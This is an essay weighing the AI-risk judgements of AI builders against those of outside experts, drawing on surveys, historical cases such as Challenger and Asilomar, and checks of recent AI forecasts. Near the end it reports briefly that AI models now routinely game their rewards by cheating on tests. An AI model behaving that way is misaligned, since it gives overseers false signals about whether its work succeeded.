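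The gap is wider at the top of the AI safety field. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, who were about to attend a summit, put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. They also expected artificial general intelligence sooner than other researchers did, with a median date of 2033. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047.

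The comparison is rough. The surveys are more than two years apart, a period of rapid progress, and the leaders' figure may include causes other than AI and covers only people who agreed to make their answers public. If the comparison is sound anyway, we can estimate how much selection it would take to turn a median of 5 percent into one of 25. The mean in the 2023 survey was 16 percent, far above the median, so a good number of researchers must have given high estimates. If a fifth of them would say 25 percent or more, the others outnumber them four to one, and they would have to be four times as likely as the others to end up at the summit to make up half of it. For example, they could be twice as likely to enter the field and then twice as likely to become one of its leaders. Both seem quite possible for organisations whose purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

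High estimates of the risk don't require special knowledge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, roughly double that of the safety leaders. The paper names self-selection first among the likely reasons for the difference. People who choose to attend such an event are more worried about extinction than those who don't. The wording and answer format also differed slightly from the original, and AI had advanced since 2023.

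AI researchers are self-selected too, so their 5 percent is not a neutral baseline for judging the safety leaders' 25 percent. Some of the people who fear AI most must have been put off a career in it, and others have moved into AI safety and no longer count as ordinary researchers. A belief can also be true even if self-selection helps explain who holds it. Doctors who worry about infections are probably more likely to become epidemiologists, but they are still the right people to consult in an epidemic because they have since learned a great deal about infections. For safety leaders, the question is how much of their 25 percent reflects views they already held and how much came from the work.

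### Lotteries and follow-up surveys

Separating the effect of selection from the effect of working in the field would require surveying the same people before and after they join. Many training programmes have more good applicants than places, and some could fill part of each class by lottery. Suppose 400 suitable applicants enter a lottery for 200 places, and 60 percent of them are worried about existential risk. Two years later the organisers survey all 400 again. If 61 percent of both winners and losers are worried, the field doesn't change people's opinions much and selection explains the views common in it. If the figures are 75 percent for the winners and 62 percent for the losers, working in the field has raised the share who are worried by about 13 points.

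Those 13 points could come from evidence or from the influence of worried colleagues. The organisers could get some idea of which by testing what people know, keeping their answers anonymous and asking which findings changed their minds. Doing the same with scholars of AI's social effects would help, since they may also absorb their departments' opinions. If sceptical recruits to a field became more worried and the most frightened became less so, it would seem much more likely that they were learning something.

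Companies could study departures in a similar way by paying an outside body to survey all employees confidentially every year, including after they leave. Readers could then see whether leavers had been more worried than their colleagues a year before they resigned, and whether they became more alarmed once they had an audience. A cheaper remedy for non-response bias, which Grace herself mentions, is for AI Impacts to offer a random group of researchers much more than 50 dollars. If far more of them replied and their median was still 5 percent, the objection about missing sceptics would be much weaker.

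Without such designs, even large changes are hard to interpret. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent of respondents said that slower progress in AI would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The profession can't have replaced most of its members in three years, so if the two samples are comparable, many researchers have changed their minds. But the questions were different, and the sort of people willing to answer a survey about AI may have changed between 2023 and 2026.

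## What do earlier technologies show about makers and outside experts?

Nobody can yet check who is right about the dangers of advanced AI. Some older technologies have existed long enough for researchers to compare early warnings with what happened and to ask whether makers and outside experts judged the same risk differently. Nuclear weapons are an obvious first case because a defender of the printing-press argument named them as an example of outsiders understanding more than the makers.

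### The Franck Report

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago urged the US government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack would make other countries distrust the United States, and that without international control of nuclear weapons, an arms race was "certain to ensue". The scientists felt obliged to speak because they knew of a danger almost nobody else had heard of, though they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" about policy.

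Franck and colleagues based their forecast of the arms race on things that physicists knew. Scientists in other countries already understood the basic facts, so secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. The Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had uranium somewhere. They thought that rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviets to take as long as 20 years.

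The committee did less well on other points. It wrote that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be possible in ten years, but the test that July released about that much energy. The Chicago laboratory worked mainly on reactors and plutonium, and the people designing the bomb were in New Mexico. The committee also doubted that fear of retaliation would prevent a surprise attack, and thought an arms race was likely to lead to war. Without a treaty, it saw no protection except scattering America's cities and industry across the country. The United States never did this, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That may be partly luck, but the committee seems to have known more about how fast Soviet physicists could work than about what governments would do with the weapons.

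The episode can't show whether makers or outsiders judge better, because the project was secret, so hardly any outsider could have had an opinion. The makers also disagreed among themselves. Days later, a panel of four senior project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. *The Manhattan Project* describes this panel as the connection between scientists and policymakers, so its members had a much better chance of being heard than Franck did. Military censors later inked out parts of his committee's report.

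### The biologists at Asilomar

In July 1974 a committee of American biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. An international meeting followed at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). The biologists there had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, what precautions to take.

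The biologists at the Asilomar Conference agreed in their summary statement that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments required only lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory, while the most dangerous required air locks, showers and bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The biologists deferred a few kinds of experiment, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. They accepted limits on their own research, but they also decided themselves when the pause would end.

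They acknowledged that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria could survive in the outside world, and that molecular biologists do not generally do the experiments that would settle it. They recommended working with people who study infection and the ecology of microbes. They also thought that many of the hazards might turn out to be smaller than they suspected. They were right, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years.

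Critics objected to what the biologists had left out. The statement has one sentence about "serious problems" that might arise from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and does not mention weapons, patents or altering human beings. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. The narrow agenda probably helped them agree in four days, but the omitted questions soon became urgent. By 1980 companies were selling shares in genetic engineering, and the Supreme Court had allowed a patent on a modified bacterium. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* says the meeting provided the model for the National Institutes of Health guidelines, but calls its broader implications controversial.

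Both cases are famous because the makers spoke up. Makers who kept quiet about a danger, or never noticed it, usually leave no report for historians to find, so these examples can't show how often makers give warning.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

In Price's example of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

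The record of earlier rockets did not support such confidence. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that with special care engineers might reduce failures to below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wasn't sure whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

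He questioned engineers after the accident, when anyone might have been gloomy. The flights that came afterwards provide a fairer test. There were 110 of them, and one, Columbia's in 2003, ended in disaster. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss was

1 − 0.99¹¹⁰ = 67%.

If the managers were right, it was about 0.1 percent.

But the engineers disagreed with each other. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail. The last column shows the probability, under each estimate, of 110 flights without such a failure.

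| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per flight | Chance of no failure in 110 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 69% |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 33% or 11% |

The main engines never destroyed a shuttle, so the outsider's estimate was probably too pessimistic, although NASA kept improving the engines. The record is too short to judge the other estimates with much confidence. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines extremely well, but their estimate was much closer to the managers' than to that of their colleagues at Marshall. They also worked for the company that sold the engines.

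Feynman made his own rough estimate of the risk. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, equivalent to 500 single-engine flights of about 500 seconds each. There had been about 16 serious failures, but only three in the second half of that running time. He guessed that at least one more unexpected problem might occur in the next 250,000 seconds, which gives a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting the faults that engineers already knew about.

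NASA's officials had more information than this, but they misread it. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In tests, a seal failed only when it was cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that nobody had designed the seals to erode at all. A new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

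He suggested that the managers may have exaggerated their confidence to keep government money coming, or may have believed what they said because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. He didn't choose between these explanations, and the danger to the astronauts was the same under both.

Feynman judged one part of the shuttle programme, its software checking, to be of the highest quality. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would and treated every error it found as very serious. Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies follows a similar principle.

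### Toxicologists and nuclear scientists

Researchers have to ask many scientists the same questions to learn how much training or employer affects their judgement, because a single accident can't show this. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon, about the risks of chemicals. Toxicologists who worked for industry thought chemicals were more benign than those in universities and government did. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic call this an "affiliation bias" in a shorter account of the survey, where Kraus appears as Neil.

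Their most revealing question was about animal tests. Industry's toxicologists had slightly more confidence than other toxicologists that such tests could predict effects on people, but they tended to have less when asked about a test that had found evidence of cancer. There can be good technical reasons to doubt a cancer finding, since laboratory animals often receive enormous doses, but it is suspicious that the doubts arose when the result was bad for business. The public trusted animal tests much more when they found cancer.

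Other surveys had similar results. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* found that in Britain, toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than academics did. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) repeated the American study in Canada and found that toxicologists' technical judgements varied with their affiliation, gender and worldview.

Scientists' views on nuclear waste also varied with their field. In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. Independently of field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organisations or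 private laboratories, or as business consultants.

The data seem to come from a survey that *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, describes in detail. The researchers wrote to randomly selected members of a large scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico, and about two-thirds replied in one state and three-quarters in the other. Non-response bias is therefore a much smaller worry than in the surveys of AI researchers. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, paid for the survey, but 31 percent of the scientists still saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in the temporary storage of nuclear waste. Among the public, 59 percent did.

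Someone who wanted to know whether a nuclear waste site was safe would need both a physicist and a biologist. The physicist can calculate how much radiation a damaged container would release, and the biologist knows more about what that radiation would do to living things. Their disagreement doesn't have to mean that one group is biased. Neither group has special authority on whether it is acceptable to impose a risk on people without their consent, because that isn't a scientific question.

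### Ecologists and molecular biologists

Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, separated training from funding more clearly, though with a small sample. They asked 62 Scandinavian scientists to sort 36 statements about genetically modified crops from strongest agreement to strongest disagreement, then looked for those who had sorted them similarly. Nearly all fell into one of two groups. One was moderately negative about the crops and stressed that their environmental effects were unpredictable. The other was favourable and stressed that the crops were useful and posed no unique risks.

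| Scientists | Stressed unpredictability | Stressed usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists, publicly funded | 13 | 0 |
| Molecular biologists at an independent foundation, publicly funded | 4 | 0 |
| Molecular biologists at universities, publicly funded | 3 | 7 |
| Molecular biologists with some or all funding from the industry | 1 | 15 |

Publicly funded molecular biologists split evenly overall, seven to seven. Kvakkestad and colleagues conclude that funding matters, and the last row supports them. But the even split depends on four people at a foundation that studied the risks. At universities, most publicly funded molecular biologists were favourable, while every ecologist was in the other group. Training therefore seems to matter too, even among scientists without industry funding.

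The table can't show whether money changed anyone's mind. Kvakkestad and colleagues say that companies may recruit people who already like the crops, or that working there may lead people to like the crops. The same applies to the foundation and its doubters. They also didn't choose the scientists at random.

The two groups seldom contradicted each other directly. The first group's strongest concern was the complexity of ecosystems, about which the second had no firm opinion. The second group cared most about judging each crop by its characteristics rather than by how it was bred, and the first was nearly neutral on that. Much of the argument between AI's builders and impact scholars is similar, with builders talking about what models will soon do and scholars talking about who is already suffering.

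Farmers' experience since then has partly vindicated both groups. Scientists who favoured the crops expected the weedkiller-tolerant ones to reduce the need for chemicals. But weeds resistant to the main weedkiller have become a serious problem for American farmers, who have often sprayed more. The doubters had worried about resistance, but mainly that it would spread from the crops to wild plants. Most resistant weeds instead evolved because farmers kept using the same chemical. Insect-resistant crops have allowed many farmers to use less insecticide, as the scientists who favoured them predicted. Neither ecologists nor molecular biologists were especially well placed to predict how farmers would spray.

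### Drug trials

Medicine provides the largest body of evidence on how commercial interests affect research, though it concerns published results rather than opinions. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, examined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on harmful side effects came from only four papers and was too weak to show a difference.

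Sloppy methods don't seem to explain this. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives the real treatment). A company can run an excellent trial and still get a favorable result by comparing its drug with a weak rival or a poor dose. More innocently, it might sponsor trials mainly of drugs it already expects to work. But sponsored studies were also less likely to reach conclusions that matched their results, and choosing promising drugs wouldn't explain that.

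The bias in sponsored drug trials is real but modest. Ignoring all of these trials would discard much sound evidence, but someone who read only their conclusions would be too optimistic about new drugs.

### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, argues in *The Certainty Trough* that makers are not always more confident than outsiders, and distinguishes people by their distance from the work. Those who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they remember the doubtful measurements and the assumptions nobody had time to check. People who are committed to the technology but only use the results are the most certain, because they see a finished number. Opponents and people committed to a rival technology are the least certain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the line dips in the middle, which gives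 the trough its name.

NASA's managers fit the pattern, as does Groves, who was more confident than Franck's committee that the American lead would last. Rocketdyne's engineers don't fit it. Although they made the engines, they were far more confident than the engineers at Marshall. The ten molecular biologists in the Scandinavian survey who developed modified crops for industry don't fit it either, since all of them belonged to the favourable group. A salary from the manufacturer may outweigh the doubts that come from doing the work.

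In their UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues apply MacKenzie's idea to AI and expect the people closest to the technology to be less certain than those one step away. Someone close to it, such as an Anthropic researcher, may be quite sure that next year's model will be more capable but very unsure that anyone can control it. The people one step away would include investors, companies that buy the models and some of the builders' own executives. If MacKenzie is right, they will tend to have too much faith in the safeguards. But he describes people's certainty, not their accuracy, so an engineer's doubts about a safeguard don't show that it will fail.

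### Where the comparison with AI fails

Industry usually gained by reassuring people about chemicals, nuclear power, modified crops and drugs, and the experts it paid tended to be reassuring. Some AI companies warn the public instead. Makers normally play risks down, so a warning from one could be a sign of very good evidence, but only if the company loses by warning, which is hard to establish, as Anthropic's case shows.

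The older studies support a more general expectation that experts tend to favour whatever suits the organisation that pays them. An AI company gains if customers think its models are powerful, and also if they think its safeguards work. Its assurance that a model is safe to sell therefore deserves similar caution to a manufacturer's drug trial, even if the tests look rigorous. Its admission that the safeguards have failed deserves less suspicion, because it goes against the company's interest. Huang's reassurances help to sell chips, so they fit the older pattern directly.

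AI also lacks the kind of record that eventually settled the argument about the shuttle. The range safety officer could count failures in thousands of rocket flights, but there is no comparable set of cases for permanent loss of control over AI.

The outside experts on AI also differ from those in the earlier cases. Ecologists and molecular biologists both judged what modified plants would do in a field, and life scientists and physicists judged the same nuclear waste. Many scholars of AI's impact study discrimination, work or the concentration of power, rather than whether an AI system could escape control. The ecologists' doubts about modified crops are a good reason to listen to an economist about jobs, but not a reason to trust a sociologist who dismisses the risk of losing control. On that risk, the closest counterpart to an ecologist is probably a computer-security specialist, or an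 AI safety researcher who isn't paid by a company that sells AI models.

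## Whose predictions about AI have been accurate?

There is no record of AI catastrophes against which to judge warnings, but some predictions about AI can already be checked. Most of these underestimated what the systems would be able to do but overestimated how fast they would change society. There are exceptions, some of them embarrassing to builders.

### A forecasting tournament in 2022

From June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were specialists in one of these subjects, and the others were "superforecasters", people who had predicted events accurately in earlier contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right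 and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

| What AI achieved | Chance that specialists gave it | Chance that superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
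| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The specialists gave each of the four outcomes a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. The outcomes therefore favour the specialists' view of AI, but all four happened largely because language models improved quickly. This makes the evidence far weaker than the likelihood ratio of about 65 that comes from multiplying the four ratios together.

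Overall, the specialists and the superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy scores on questions within the specialists' own fields. This may be partly because the specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The specialists' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their smaller error on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

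Common scoring rules also give similar scores to two very bad forecasts. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Lower scores are better. For the Olympiad, the specialists would get (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95. An uninformed guess of 50 percent would get 0.25.

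Participants in both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individually they did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the recent trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, though still no better than continuing the trend. Someone who wants to know what AI will do next year could therefore reasonably extend the recent trend instead of relying on well-known individuals.

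The tournament doesn't directly compare builders with impact scholars, and its experts were an unusual group. According to figures from the full report, cited in reader comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end.

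### Mathematics in the summer and autumn of 2026

In September 2026, Gebru and Bender judged that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. Their judgment is a useful test of how well critics assess AI's abilities because so much happened in the following two months.

Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorted AI's results into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that mathematicians had complained about the scholarship of ten results OpenAI released in August. In September OpenAI announced that a model had helped it solve the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) objected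 that the model had not properly cited the people whose recent work the whole approach was based on. The post quoted Tristan Buckmaster, who had used language models on closely related equations. Buckmaster credited the ideas to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and thought Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

In October AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings. The hypothesis was that no method of solving the puzzle could avoid similar exponential growth in the time it takes, and many other results in computer science depended on it. AFP's *Shock, vindication,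 regret* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day that their models had disproved it.

OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead an outside group that would check and explain its result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Xu Yue (2026) reports in China Science Daily that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group produced a clearer one. OpenAI had also verified the result with Lean, a program that checks proofs. Impagliazzo and Paturi's confirmation is especially credible because the result disproved their own hypothesis.

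The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, found the proof with Claude and that it runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code that verify it. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, differ. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists had regarded this conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem.

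Gebru and Bender were describing results that already existed, so later events can't make their description false. But they offered it as a reason not to believe that something extraordinary was under way, and a reader who relied on it would have been badly prepared for the next nine weeks. Novelty was also a poor measure of ability, because a proof can use only familiar techniques and still settle a question that defeated everyone who knew them.

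Anthropic does not seem to have foreseen how close the proof was either. Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis failed, but Claude made progress on a related problem by proving that at least 67.2 percent of the relevant numbers behave as the hypothesis requires, up from 41.6 percent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, said that the company did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. That may still be correct, since the November proof could have used other techniques, but the statement gave readers no reason to expect a proof 102 days later. In 2025 the median expert on another of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040.

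Terence Tao, a mathematician outside the AI companies, made one of the better forecasts. He predicted in 2023 that AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* judges that he was right. He knew how mathematicians work and had tried the tools himself. However, many mathematicians made predictions that year, and people tend to quote the ones that came true.

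None of this shows that AI is equally good at other tasks. After OpenAI released an earlier set of results, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had not disclosed its procedure or its failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or it might depend on a program such as Lean to check its answers. The later proofs don't settle which is true, because Lean could check them too.

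They also don't show that AI's mathematics will soon change anything outside mathematics. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a switch puzzle must be before OpenAI's new method does anything cleverer than trying every setting. The faster of the method's two versions needs a puzzle with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches or rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a puzzle that large, so although the result overturned a central assumption of the theory, it won't make scheduling software faster.

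### LeCun and the errors that add up

LeCun has doubted language models more consistently than most people with his knowledge of neural networks. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn this. By early 2023 OpenAI's models could correctly answer questions about such situations.

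In 2023 he offered a more general argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost never right. By this reasoning, a correct proof of 250,000 pages is practically impossible.

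LeCun's formula is weak because it assumes that the model cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and a checker rejects every wrong step so that the model can try it again. The model then needs about 2,000 attempts on average, and a proof twice as long needs only twice as many. The formula may still describe long tasks in which mistakes go unnoticed until it is too late to fix them, such as planning a company's next five years. That would fit the gap Kapoor and colleagues describe between AI's results on checkable and open-ended work.

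LeCun's current forecast is too vague to score. In May 2026 he told Axios that today's approach would not reach human-level AI "for quite a while". His company, AMI Labs, is building systems meant to overcome the limits he sees in language models. He would therefore benefit if he is right, but he held this view before he had the company.

He also told Axios, correctly, that AI researchers have long expected human-level machines too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In December 2024 Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but by any ordinary standard it did not. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Six months later this was nowhere near true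 of the software industry, though Amodei said that autumn that it was true at Anthropic. He seems to have expected the rest of the industry to change as quickly as his own company.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

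The ten years have now passed. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology and struggled to fill vacancies for qualified radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 percent more radiologists that year than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

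That defence is reasonable about the technology, since AI has become very good at finding particular abnormalities in particular kinds of scan. But hospitals were deciding whether to train radiologists, who also talk to other doctors, choose which scans to do, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis.

Demand for scans can change too. Suppose reading images takes up 40 percent of a radiologist's time and AI halves it. Each patient then needs 20 percent less of the radiologist's time. If scans become quicker and cheaper, and doctors order 25 percent more of them, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Hinton could not have predicted from his knowledge of neural networks how many more scans doctors would order.

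If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would have begun around 2021, because an American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school. Hinton does not always exaggerate, though, since he used to expect machines smarter than people to arrive much later than he does now.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period runs until May 2030, so he has not been wrong yet. The word "could" also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, since someone who puts the chance at only 5 percent can say the same thing. He would need to have given a probability to get credit for being right if it happens.

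*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence so far, which is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19 percent but reported no widespread displacement of workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Another 2026 study found that employment in the most exposed American sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, while wages there had not fallen.

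So Amodei may have identified the right group of workers, and McCrory, his head of economics, was still right in July that AI had not materially raised unemployment. For unemployment to reach even 10 percent by 2030, the effect would have to spread far beyond people in their early twenties. That could happen if AI agents improve quickly enough, as Amodei expects.

Most people at AI companies don't seem to share his forecast. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI company employees and policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, somewhat faster than official forecasts. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall only slightly, about as much as an ageing population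 would explain.

The experts expected much larger effects if AI came to surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, they predicted that labour force participation would fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or some 10 million lost jobs. They disagreed more about the economic effects of such systems than about how soon the systems would arrive. They also disagreed far more within each group than between groups, so someone's profession or employer is a poor guide to their predictions. Nobody can score these forecasts before 2030.

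### Programmers who thought they were faster

Sometimes every group asked for a prediction is wrong, as happened in a study METR began in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Before the results came in, METR asked the programmers, a group of economists and a group of machine-learning experts how much difference AI would make.

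| | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' prediction | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 119 minutes |

The programmers' advance predictions were the least wrong, perhaps because they knew their own projects. But even after doing the work, they believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had made the work take about a fifth longer. First-hand experience, which builders are supposed to have and scholars to lack, didn't show them whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down, and it took a randomised experiment to find out.

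The study included only 16 programmers, so its measurement was imprecise, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. It also tested the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment with newer tools that August, and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited programmers about 4 percent less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect.

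METR thought that the real benefit was probably larger, because self-selection had distorted the experiment. Some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR decided to redesign the study. The earlier finding of a 19 percent slowdown is a good measurement, but it is out of date as evidence about AI in late 2026 because programmers have since replaced the tools it tested.

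### The lawyers and the parrots

Impact scholars have a good record on a different kind of prediction, about how people respond to AI. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," the 2021 paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, warned that people tend to find meaning in fluent text even when the model that produced it doesn't understand it. Two years later, a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Many other lawyers have since made the same mistake.

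Gebru, Bender and their co-authors gave no date and no estimate of how often this harm would occur, so no scoring rule can compare them with the tournament's forecasters. But before most people had used a chatbot, they described how it would come about. Their prediction depended on how readers behave, which Bender, as a linguist, knew well, rather than on how good the models would become at mathematics, where her judgement has been less reliable.

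AI safety researchers have had a similar success. In 2016, Amodei, Christiano and four co-authors warned that AI systems would game their rewards, and models now routinely do so by cheating on tests.

### Why none of this tests forecasts of extinction

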